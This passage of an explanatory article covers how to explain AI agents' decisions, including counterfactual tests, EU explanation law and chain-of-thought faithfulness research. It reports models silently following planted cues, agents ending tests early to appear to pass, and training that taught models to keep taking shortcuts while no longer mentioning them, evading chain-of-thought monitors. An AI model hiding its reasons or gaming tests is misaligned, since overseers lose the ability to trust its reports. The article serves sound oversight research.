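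The second part used records of agents at work. One agent, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, handled 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. Another, running on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 research tasks on the web and completed two. GPT-5 then read the execution trace of each run (the time-ordered record of actions and results) and judged whether the agent had broken any of six rules. The rules required the agent to follow the user's intent, keep to its plan, choose suitable tools, use them correctly, recover from errors and keep track of the current state of the task. An agent breaks the last rule if, for example, it keeps using a booking detail that has since changed.

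In the airline tasks, the judge found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this problem and 73.5% of those without it. The difference is 36 percentage points, or the 49% relative reduction that the paper gives as its headline figure.

These percentages are based on few runs. They correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes and does not explain the difference. With six rules to test, one could stand out partly by chance. Most of the other rules separated failures from successes less clearly, and incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones (45.2% against 31.6%). The web tasks showed no such effect for state tracking, but with only two successes they were unlikely to show one.

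Using a model as judge made it practical to apply the same six rules to every run. Chaduvula and colleagues sensibly did not tell GPT-5 which runs had failed, but a trace may contain hints, such as an error message near the end, that could lead the model to search harder for a cause. They acknowledge that the judgements are partly subjective, and they report no comparison with human reviewers. The flag would also not be enough to diagnose a single run, since it was absent from 9 of the 19 failures and present in 6 successes.

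For the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no answers, one for each rule. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these answers, then applied SHAP to the regression. Following the user's intent was the most important rule (0.47), just ahead of state tracking and correct tool use (both about 0.42). They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to accompany failure but can't locate where a particular run went wrong.

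The conclusion may be true, but this experiment could not have come out any other way. SHAP's inputs were the judge's six answers about a whole run, which contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have found the failing step from them. The judge had the full trace. SHAP was also explaining the regression, not the agent. The experiment doesn't measure how often the judge found the right step either, which would have required runs with a known decisive error, like those Deng and colleagues used. The study also evaluates attribution by different criteria in its two halves, stability in the first and location in the second.

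A fairer test would treat the steps as the players. Researchers would replace a step's result with something neutral, let the agent continue, and record whether the outcome changed. Abbasi and Heindorf do something similar with the parts of a question, some of which depend on earlier parts. Chaduvula and colleagues write that attribution for single steps can be informative if it comes with the agent's alternatives and its state at that point, but they did not test this.

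A run of 27 steps, the average for the naturally failed runs in the study by Duan and colleagues, has about 134 million possible groups of steps. The 50 airline runs cost 11.36 dollars, or about 23 cents each, so at one run per group, an exact division would cost some 30 million dollars for a single failure. Sampling would make this affordable, but the agent may also behave differently each time it runs, and it is not obvious what a neutral search result looks like. An empty result would not be neutral, because the agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues readily took empty results as a sign of safety.

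Even with an unlimited budget, attribution can only divide credit among the inputs or steps it receives. In the earlier case where the agent skipped the exposure lookup, B led A by one point, and a Shapley division would credit that entire lead to severity. This would describe the agent's arithmetic accurately, but an operator reading it wouldn't learn that A's machine is open to the internet.

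## Asking what would have changed the ranking

If the company disconnected A's machine from the internet, A's priority would drop from 19 to 11. C has 13 and B has 12, so A would fall from first place to third. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement that a different input would have led to a different outcome.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan because the applicant earns £30,000, but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the lender's model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal the model.

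To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the score the person wanted. The first term grows as the altered score gets further from $y'$, and $d$ grows as $x'$ gets further from $x$. The computer raises $\lambda$ until the altered score is close enough to $y'$.

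A good counterfactual changes few inputs, because people can't do much with a list of twenty small adjustments. Wachter and colleagues therefore add up the absolute change in each input, divided by how much that input typically varies. Adding up squared changes instead tends to spread small adjustments over every input. (Their measure of typical variation is the median distance from the median, which needs adapting for yes-or-no inputs such as exposure. If more than half of the findings share a value, it is zero, and the calculation divides by zero.)

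The altered case also has to be possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. One version of the search returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. Similarly, an asset value of −2 would put A last in the queue, but the company has no negative ratings.

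Finally, the change has to alter the ranking. Lowering A's severity from 8 to 7 reduces its priority from 19 to 17, but A still ranks first, so this change doesn't explain its position.

### Several true answers

Each row below changes one fact about the queue and leaves the rest alone.

| What is different | New priority | New order |
|---|---|---|
| A's machine is not exposed | A: 11 | C, B, A |
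| A's severity is 4.9 | A: 12.8 | C, A, B |
| B's machine is exposed | B: 21 | B, A, C |
| B's asset value is 4 | B: 21 | B, A, C |
| C's severity is 8.1 | C: 19.2 | C, A, B |

Each of the five changes would move A out of first place, so the question "what would have had to be different?" has more than one correct answer. In the last three rows, A's priority is still 19, and A drops only because another finding overtakes it. A tool that varies only A's inputs would miss these three changes.

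The most useful answer depends on what the person can do with it. The company can take A's machine offline, but it can't make the flaw less severe. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, because the closest one may involve something the person can't change. An operator who suspects a mistake would find the third row most useful, because exposure comes from a lookup that could have failed.

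An input can affect a model's prediction even when a counterfactual leaves that input unchanged. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two values in their data, their search for counterfactuals changed every Black student's race to white, showing that the network's predictions depended on race. The search left white students' race unchanged, although the same network had made their predictions.

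Removing one piece of evidence at a time can also miss reasons that were each sufficient on their own. Suppose an agent dismisses an alert because the traffic came from the company's own scanner and a scan was scheduled, and either fact would have been enough. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. An engineer would have to remove both to see the effect, and with ten pieces of evidence there are 45 pairs to test.

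### Rerunning an agent

Each counterfactual takes one line of arithmetic with the formula, but with an agent, an engineer has to go back to the step where a piece of evidence arrived, remove or alter it, let the agent continue and compare the decisions. For example, she could change the lookup result for A from "reachable" to "not reachable". If A still comes first, the agent either ignored exposure or had another sufficient reason. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software for the mechanical part of this process, which sits between an agent and its tools, records each call and can change the response before the agent reads it.

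Comparing a run that includes a piece of evidence with one that leaves it out can mislead, because an agent may decide differently on identical evidence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the output of commercial models can vary even with that randomness turned off. Suppose an agent dismisses a certain alert in 80% of runs, whether or not it sees the result of a particular search. If an engineer runs it once with the result and once without, the verdicts will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and she may wrongly conclude that the search mattered.

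She can repeat both versions and compare how often each ends in a dismissal. She has to repeat the unchanged version too, because the original verdict may have been unusual. With 20 runs of each, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and with 100 runs of each, up to about 11. Her answer is a change in probability, for instance that the search result raised the chance of dismissal from 30% to 80%.

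The airline runs described earlier cost about 23 cents each, so 20 reruns for each of five searches would cost about 23 dollars. That is a small sum for one disputed dismissal, but doing the same for all 4,330 alerts an average organisation receives each day would cost almost 100,000 dollars a day.

The agent's surroundings also change. By the time someone asks, the company may have repaired the machine or deleted old logs, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The engineer can play back recorded results, but the altered evidence may lead the agent to run a new search, for which there is no recorded result. If the agent can block addresses or shut down machines, she also needs to run it on a copy of the network.

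If changing the lookup result also changes the agent's later steps, the final ranking may reflect several effects. After reading "not reachable", the agent might look elsewhere, find signs of an attack and put A first for a new reason. Rerunning all the later steps measures the total effect of the lookup, including the searches it prompted. The engineer can hold the later results fixed to isolate the effect on the final judgement, but the agent may then read "not reachable" next to a log of connections from the internet. It may react to that contradiction instead of to the lookup.

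### Replaying failed runs

Deng and colleagues had a language model judge which step of a failed run was the decisive error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, instead look for it by correcting the steps one at a time. A language model reads the failed run and the right answer, then proposes a small correction to the first step. The agents redo everything after it. If they fail again, the model corrects the second step of the original run, and so on until a correction leads to success.

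In one of their cases, agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024, and they wrongly answered "North". Step 6 contained an obvious programming error, but the wrong answer came from step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. The mismatch became apparent only at step 11.

The procedure tries each correction only once, so luck can produce a wrong label. If the agents would succeed in a fifth of fresh attempts, and five harmless steps come before the real error, there is a 67% chance that correcting at least one of the five will appear to fix the run. The correcting model also has the right answer and might reveal some of it, although it is instructed to repair the step without revealing the whole solution.

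Zhang and colleagues used more than 2,000 labelled runs, some with planted errors, to train a small model to identify the decisive step from the log alone. They tested it on two sets of unfamiliar failures without giving it the right answers. It found the exact step in 20.7% of one set and 37.3% of the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model from 2025, scored 19.0% and 38.8%. Both models missed the exact step in most cases, so reading a log is still a poor substitute for replaying the run.

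An operator who questions a dismissal doesn't know the right answer, so she can't use this method to find a mistake. She can still ask which step would have changed the verdict if it had been altered. The answer shows what the verdict depended on, whether or not it was correct.

### Checks built into the decision

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, made counterfactual tests a routine part of sorting money-laundering alerts. Their system handles each alert in four stages:

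1. A search collects evidence, including the rule that raised the alert, the customer's profile, related transactions, bank policies and similar past cases.
2. A language model decides to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert. It cites evidence for its claims and lists contrary or missing evidence separately.
3. An automatic check confirms that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match. If they don't, the model tries again.
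4. The model proposes small, plausible changes that should reverse the decision, such as removing a link to a risky business partner. A separate scoring program tests whether they do. The model then runs again on the altered facts, and its reasons have to change accordingly.

The researchers also removed an important cited item and reran the model. A model that had relied on the item should change its reasoning or decision, whereas one that had cited it without using it might not.

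Banks rarely release real data, so the study used artificial data. The main set has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records. The last two columns below show the share of alerts for which the system found a small reversing change, and the score on the removal test.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Reversing change found | Removal test |
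|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Trained model, alert data | 0.42 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Trained model, transaction network | 0.46 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the retrieved evidence. The counterfactual checks mainly improved the last two columns, but for 42% of alerts even the full system found no change that would have reversed the ranking.

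Those two columns are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. The scoring program determines whether a change reverses the outcome, so a counterfactual that is true of that program may be false of the language model whose decision it is supposed to explain. The removal test partly measures whether the model stops citing the missing item, which the automatic check in stage 3 already enforces by rejecting citations of items that aren't there. Torres and colleagues also don't name the language models, give margins of error or report results for the artificial data sets separately.

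To save money, they suggest running the full procedure only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. This makes sense for a bank that wants to defend its escalations, but it would leave out the alerts that the system confidently dismisses, which are the ones nobody else is likely to look at.

### How much a verdict rests on the scanner

A model may accurately report the evidence it relied on and still have been wrong to rely on it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how far language models trust a scanner, a program that analyses code without running it. They took pairs of functions (short blocks of code), one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and asked models whether each was safe. They kept the code the same and changed the scanner's notes. For some flawed functions, they invented a note that the missing safety check was present, and for some repaired ones,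 a note that the check was missing. A model could refute either note by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 flawed functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about them. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect, as the share of repaired functions that the model correctly cleared rose from 67% to 79%. The alarms prompted the model to look for the check, which it usually found.

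Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, having fixed their hypothesis and analysis beforehand. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what the note claimed:

- Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)
- Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

The shifts averaged +0.11 and −0.06. In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's eleven model configurations.

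The models seem to have accepted assurances more because they didn't check them than because they couldn't. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified raised detection from 64% to 82% in the initial test, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and showing the model which ones had failed worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% on unseen functions, although a second model gained only six points, which was not statistically significant.

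The study covers C and C++ functions taken out of context, and all the models came from Chinese developers. It also shows how much the models relied on the notes on average, but not why they reached any single verdict. When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had recognised with true notes and recognised one that it had missed. Some of those eleven changes may be random, and only repeated runs on the same function could show which. The average should still concern anyone who lets an agent close findings, because a false assurance makes the agent more likely to dismiss a real flaw, and that mistake goes unnoticed.

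### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to ask such questions about decisions that affect them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, but in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that people are entitled to one.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. According to the judgment (reproduced on BAILII), Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores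 that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

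The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful, which a plausible letter about equal weights would not meet. The Court suggests counterfactuals as one suitable form of explanation but doesn't require them. A counterfactual alone might not be enough, since "you would have passed at another address" leaves out what other data the company used.

This right covers automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A bank customer could invoke it if the bank's software closed their account, but an operator with a question about a server could not.

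Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision. People can ask the organisation to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it seriously affects them and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, and it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure.

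It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July. For high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so it appears to have kept the August 2026 date. But the postponed sections include the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that rule applies. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so if a bank's software blocks a payment, the customer would probably have to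 rely on the GDPR.

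## The reasons a system gives for itself

Rerunning an agent takes money, time and access to the system, but asking it why B came last takes a few seconds. An agent built on a language model will nearly always answer, and it has usually written something about its reasons before anyone asks, so an operator may have as many as three texts to examine.

The chain of thought is the text the model writes while it works towards a decision. For the invented queue, it might include the line "B is the most severe, but its machine can't be reached from the internet, so it gets 9 + 3 = 12, behind C with 13." This text becomes input for what the model writes next, so it can help produce the decision, and a mistake in it may be what put B last. Suppliers of commercial models often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought.

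The note on the operator's screen is much shorter, perhaps "B: not reachable from the internet". She has time to read it, and it gives what the model presents as its main reason. But the model writes the note for a reader, usually after choosing the order, and the note has room for only one or two reasons.

If the operator asks afterwards, she can choose the question, such as why A came before B. The model then composes its answer from whatever remains in the conversation. Some systems delete the chain of thought once a task is finished, so the model has little more information than an outsider reading the log. It may give a likely reason instead of the real one, like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. Its answer is most useful when it contains a claim that an engineer can test. If the agent says that B would have come first on an exposed machine, the engineer can change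 the lookup result and see whether B then comes first.

Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. This interpretation is justified only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test faithfulness by planting a cue in the prompt or by altering the chain of thought.

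### Planting a cue

A cue is a piece of information that might sway a decision, usually information that shouldn't. Researchers add a cue, check whether the decision changes, and then check whether the model's text mentions the cue. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an early version of this test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed only in a biasing feature. The models' chains of thought did not mention that feature.

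Suppose an agent ranks the three findings by its own judgement instead of the formula. An engineer adds a comment to the inventory entry for B's machine: "Head of sales asked about this one." The comment contains no information about the risk. She runs the agent 100 times with the comment and 100 times without it.

| | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that put B first | 4 | 64 |
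| Of these, runs whose reasoning gives the comment as a reason | – | 16 |

The comment moved B to the top in about 60 of the 100 runs, but the model acknowledged this in only 16 of the 64 runs that put B first, or 25%. In the other 48, it might have written that B has the highest severity, which is true and would satisfy most operators. (About four of the 64 runs would have put B first anyway, and nobody can tell which. Even if all four were among the silent ones, the rate would rise only to 16 out of 60, or 27%.)

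The invented figure of 25% is close to what Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added hints to questions. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint in its chain of thought about a quarter of the time on average. In one hint, a Stanford professor favours answer A. In another, a message says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer is A.

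Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, but researchers have found similar omissions in much newer models.

### What reaches the operator

A model may mention a cue in its chain of thought but leave it out of the answer that people see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 12 open-weight models, which answered 498 questions accompanied by six kinds of misleading hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched both texts for words that refer to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

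| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never used such a word in its answer, while Qwen3.5-27B confined the words to its reasoning in only 19.6% of cases. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of cases had a matching word in both texts, but when they used information they weren't supposed to have, 62.7% had one only in the reasoning. Young suspects training causes this, because rewards based on the final answer may teach a model to leave out of that answer whatever looks bad.

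Searching for words is a crude method because chains of thought often run to thousands of words and may contain "pattern" or "source" by coincidence. The true gap between the two texts could therefore be smaller. A gap of this size is still a good reason to give investigators the chain of thought as well as the note on the screen, which resembles the visible answer.

### Cues that arrive through a search

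The cue in such tests is usually part of the user's message, but an agent that sorts alerts gets most of its information from tool calls. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people take sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's preference. The information was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

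They measured three rates, each of which the invented test can illustrate:

- The cue-following rate is the share of all answers that follow the cue (64 of 100, or 0.64).
- The admission rate is the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning states the decision to follow the cue (16 of 64, or 0.25).
- The silent-following rate is the cue-following rate × (1 − the admission rate), here 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48.

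The silent-following rate, which is how often a model follows a cue without admitting it, matters most to an operator, because a model that rarely admits following cues does little harm if it rarely follows them.

All 15 models had lower admission rates when the cue came from a tool call. Silent following was 0.03 to 0.21 higher, depending on the model. Every model also had a lower admission rate with raw material than with a plain summary, and differences in clarity did not fully explain this.

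Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without mentioning them. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

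Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model decide to make one, and their questions were about opinions, not threats. But an agent would see a comment like the one from the head of sales through an inventory lookup, so tests that put the cue in the question probably make such agents look more candid than they are.

### Altering the reasoning

Planting a cue can reveal what the text leaves out. An engineer can edit the text to test whether the decision depends on what it does contain. She might change "can't be reached from the internet" to "can be reached" and let the model continue. If B moves to first place, the order depended on that sentence. If B stays last, the model may have chosen the order before writing the text, or it may have used the lookup result, which still contains the original fact. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023,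 cutting chains of thought short, corrupting them and rewording them. Young recounts that models could still reach correct answers afterward.

A chain of thought can pass this test but fail the cue test. For example, the comment from the head of sales might lead the model to write at length about B's severity, and writing that passage might then lead it to put B first. Editing the passage would change the order, even though the passage never mentions the comment.

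Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine the links between steps. They work out which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measure how much the model also relies on the others. Reliance that the logic doesn't account for counts as unfaithful. In mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, it was more common when the model was less certain, but it had little consistent connection with whether the answer was right. An operator who learns that B was harmless after all therefore can't conclude that the stated reasons were the real ones. (Researchers can also intervene inside the model, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found that concepts which affected the answer did not always appear in the text.)

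A written explanation can also influence another model. In AIDA, for example, a second agent reviews the first one's verdict. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a checking model 400 questions, each with evidence, a proposed answer and an explanation. They changed only the explanation and recorded how often the model changed its verdict on whether the evidence supported the answer. The ranges cover three sets of questions.

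| Change to the explanation | Checker asked only about the answer | Checker also told to check the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same meaning | 0–2.5% | 1–4% |
| False or contradictory fact inserted | 10–22% | 34–55% |

Some of these changes were correct, since a checker should reject a false explanation. But a single yes or no doesn't show whether it rejected the explanation or the answer. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on one set of questions with a false fact inserted, the checker accepted 90% of the answers and only 12% of the explanations. However, in a hand-checked sample of 42 properly corrupted explanations, it wrongly accepted 16.

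Accurate explanations changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most one percentage point compared with no explanation. Designers who pass reasons from one agent to another should therefore not expect the extra text alone to improve the second agent's decisions.

### Why the rates differ so much

The figures in these studies measure different things, and they depend heavily on what counts as an admission, as Young's responses to the professor hint show. A keyword search found a match in the reasoning in 97.5% of the cases where a model followed the professor. In a companion study on the same questions and models, a language model judged the whole chain of thought and put the rate for that hint at 53.9%, the lowest of the six hints. The two rates can differ because a model can mention a professor without presenting the professor's opinion as its reason.

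Language models used as judges also disagree about how often a chain of thought admits to using a cue. Gema and colleagues had two judges read the same chains of thought, and one found more admissions than the other for every model tested. Both found lower admission rates for cues from tool calls than for other cues, so this difference is more reliable than the rates themselves.

Researchers also differ in how they decide that a cue had an effect. On a multiple-choice question, a model may pick the hinted answer by chance. Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including some that the model might have given without it. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the chain of thought would not be a fault.

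Researchers also disagree about whether an omission makes a text unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because turning a model's vast internal calculation into a few paragraphs always loses something. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The distinction is sound, but it won't help the operator much if the omitted fact is the reason B came first.

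### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The most important difference between the tests may be how much thought the cue requires. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and for each token it performs one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. If the calculation fits into a single pass, the model doesn't have to write any of it down.

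Following a professor's hint takes hardly any calculation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that such hints therefore reveal little about the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as planning sabotage, which probably takes more thought. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake software update that gave the answer as the length of a line of text plus 4,002. METR then asked each model for each clue's answer without letting it reason first. It classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model was right at most 1% of the time, and as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time. All three hints that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial.

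The models then received mathematics problems they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose from, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. A separate model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on trivial clues.

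METR concludes that a chain of thought can be informative without being strictly faithful, and recommends treating it as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. There is strong evidence that a chain of thought can help detect that something odd happened, but weaker evidence that it can explain why a system ranked one thing above another.

Under METR's looser definition, a model passes if it writes that it saw some numbers in a dream and then works through the sum from the clue. The model shows its steps but gives a false source for them. An operator who asks why B came first needs to know that a comment in the inventory was the reason.

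Missing working is also easy to notice in METR's problems. A hard mathematics problem takes many steps to solve, so a correct answer without any working looks suspicious. But putting B first without any working doesn't look suspicious, because "severity 9" sounds like reason enough.

The operator's supplier can run a rough version of METR's test by asking the agent to rank the findings immediately, with no written reasoning. If the order changes, the written reasoning probably affected the ranking. If it stays the same, the agent may not have needed to write anything down. Ranking the three findings in the invented queue takes only a few small sums, which a current model can do without writing them out. An investigation in which each search depends on the last is more likely to require written reasoning. Even then, a model might need to write out its sums but not the comment that influenced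 its ranking.

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model could solve problems that would take about six minutes. The models METR tested date from 2025, so some of the clues that forced them to write might be trivial for today's models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing, and forecasts that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the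 properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

### Catching misconduct without a full explanation

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also sets aside the question of whether a chain of thought is complete. It asks whether a monitor, usually another model, can use the text to work out something about the writer's behaviour, for instance whether it cheated on a programming test. The measure is

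g-mean² = (share of bad runs caught) × (share of good runs cleared)

METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962 ≈ 0.96. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25. Monitors generally did better when the models reasoned for longer.

Reading an agent's reasoning can make its misbehaviour much easier to detect. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment from 2025 in which an agent could end its tests early to make it look as if it had passed. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The benefit was much smaller in the study by Gema and colleagues. Reading the reasoning made their stronger monitor slightly better at recognising answers that followed a cue from the user's message, but not detectably better when the cue came from a tool call.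 Perhaps the reasoning helped more in the OpenAI experiment because cheating on a test takes planning, which leaves traces in the text, whereas a system can lean towards a preference without planning to.

False alarms are a problem when misconduct is rare, just as they are when attacks are rare. METR's detector would wrongly flag about 165 of 4,330 honestly handled alerts.

When a single ranking is disputed, the chain of thought is best used as a list of possible causes to test. Anthropic's investigators work this way when they study misbehaviour by AI models. They read the reasoning cautiously, then compare similar runs and remove parts of the situation to see what changes the behaviour.

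### When training punishes the text

If the chain of thought reveals that a model takes shortcuts, developers may be tempted to penalize the model for writing about them. In training, a model gets a score for each attempt and changes in whatever way raises that score. It can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If shortcuts still earn points, the model scores higher by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

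Google accidentally applied a penalty of this kind to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

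Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was disappearing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Similarly, in OpenAI's 2025 experiments, training that penalized the reasoning reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model stopped writing about it.

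After such training, the absence of any mention of a shortcut is weaker evidence that none was taken. Suppose that a tenth of all runs involve a shortcut, and that the other runs never mention one. At the rates Google measured, the chance that a run with no mention involves a shortcut would rise from 1.2% to 3.9%. The larger problem is that nobody can calculate the new figure without an independent way to detect shortcuts, which the chain of thought was supposed to provide.

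OpenAI also graded chains of thought by mistake during training, but it investigated and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research found most of that argument persuasive in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Google's result comes from one small run, so it shows that a penalty can hide shortcuts but doesn't show how often that will happen. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to consider the effect on chains of thought before changing how they train a model, because the value of those chains as evidence may be fragile.

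The notes on the operator's screen could deteriorate in the same way without any penalty. Suppose a vendor trains the agent on analysts' ratings of its notes. Such ratings reward notes that sound right. If the agent put B last because of an outdated inventory, and wrote that B's machine matters little to the business, it would get the top rating.

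## Reading the model's internal activity

Training can stop a model from mentioning a consideration that still affects its decision. Engineers with access to the model can also examine what it computes between reading its input and producing each word.

A language model turns every token it reads into a long list of numbers, and each layer updates the list in turn. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, at the first layer the list encodes little more than the token. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations, and they can represent conclusions that never appear in the text.

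The invented agent described earlier put B first because of a comment from the head of sales, but wrote only about severity. If the comment changed the order, it must have changed some of the model's activations. Those changes are hard to find among thousands of unlabeled numbers.

### Is the concept there?

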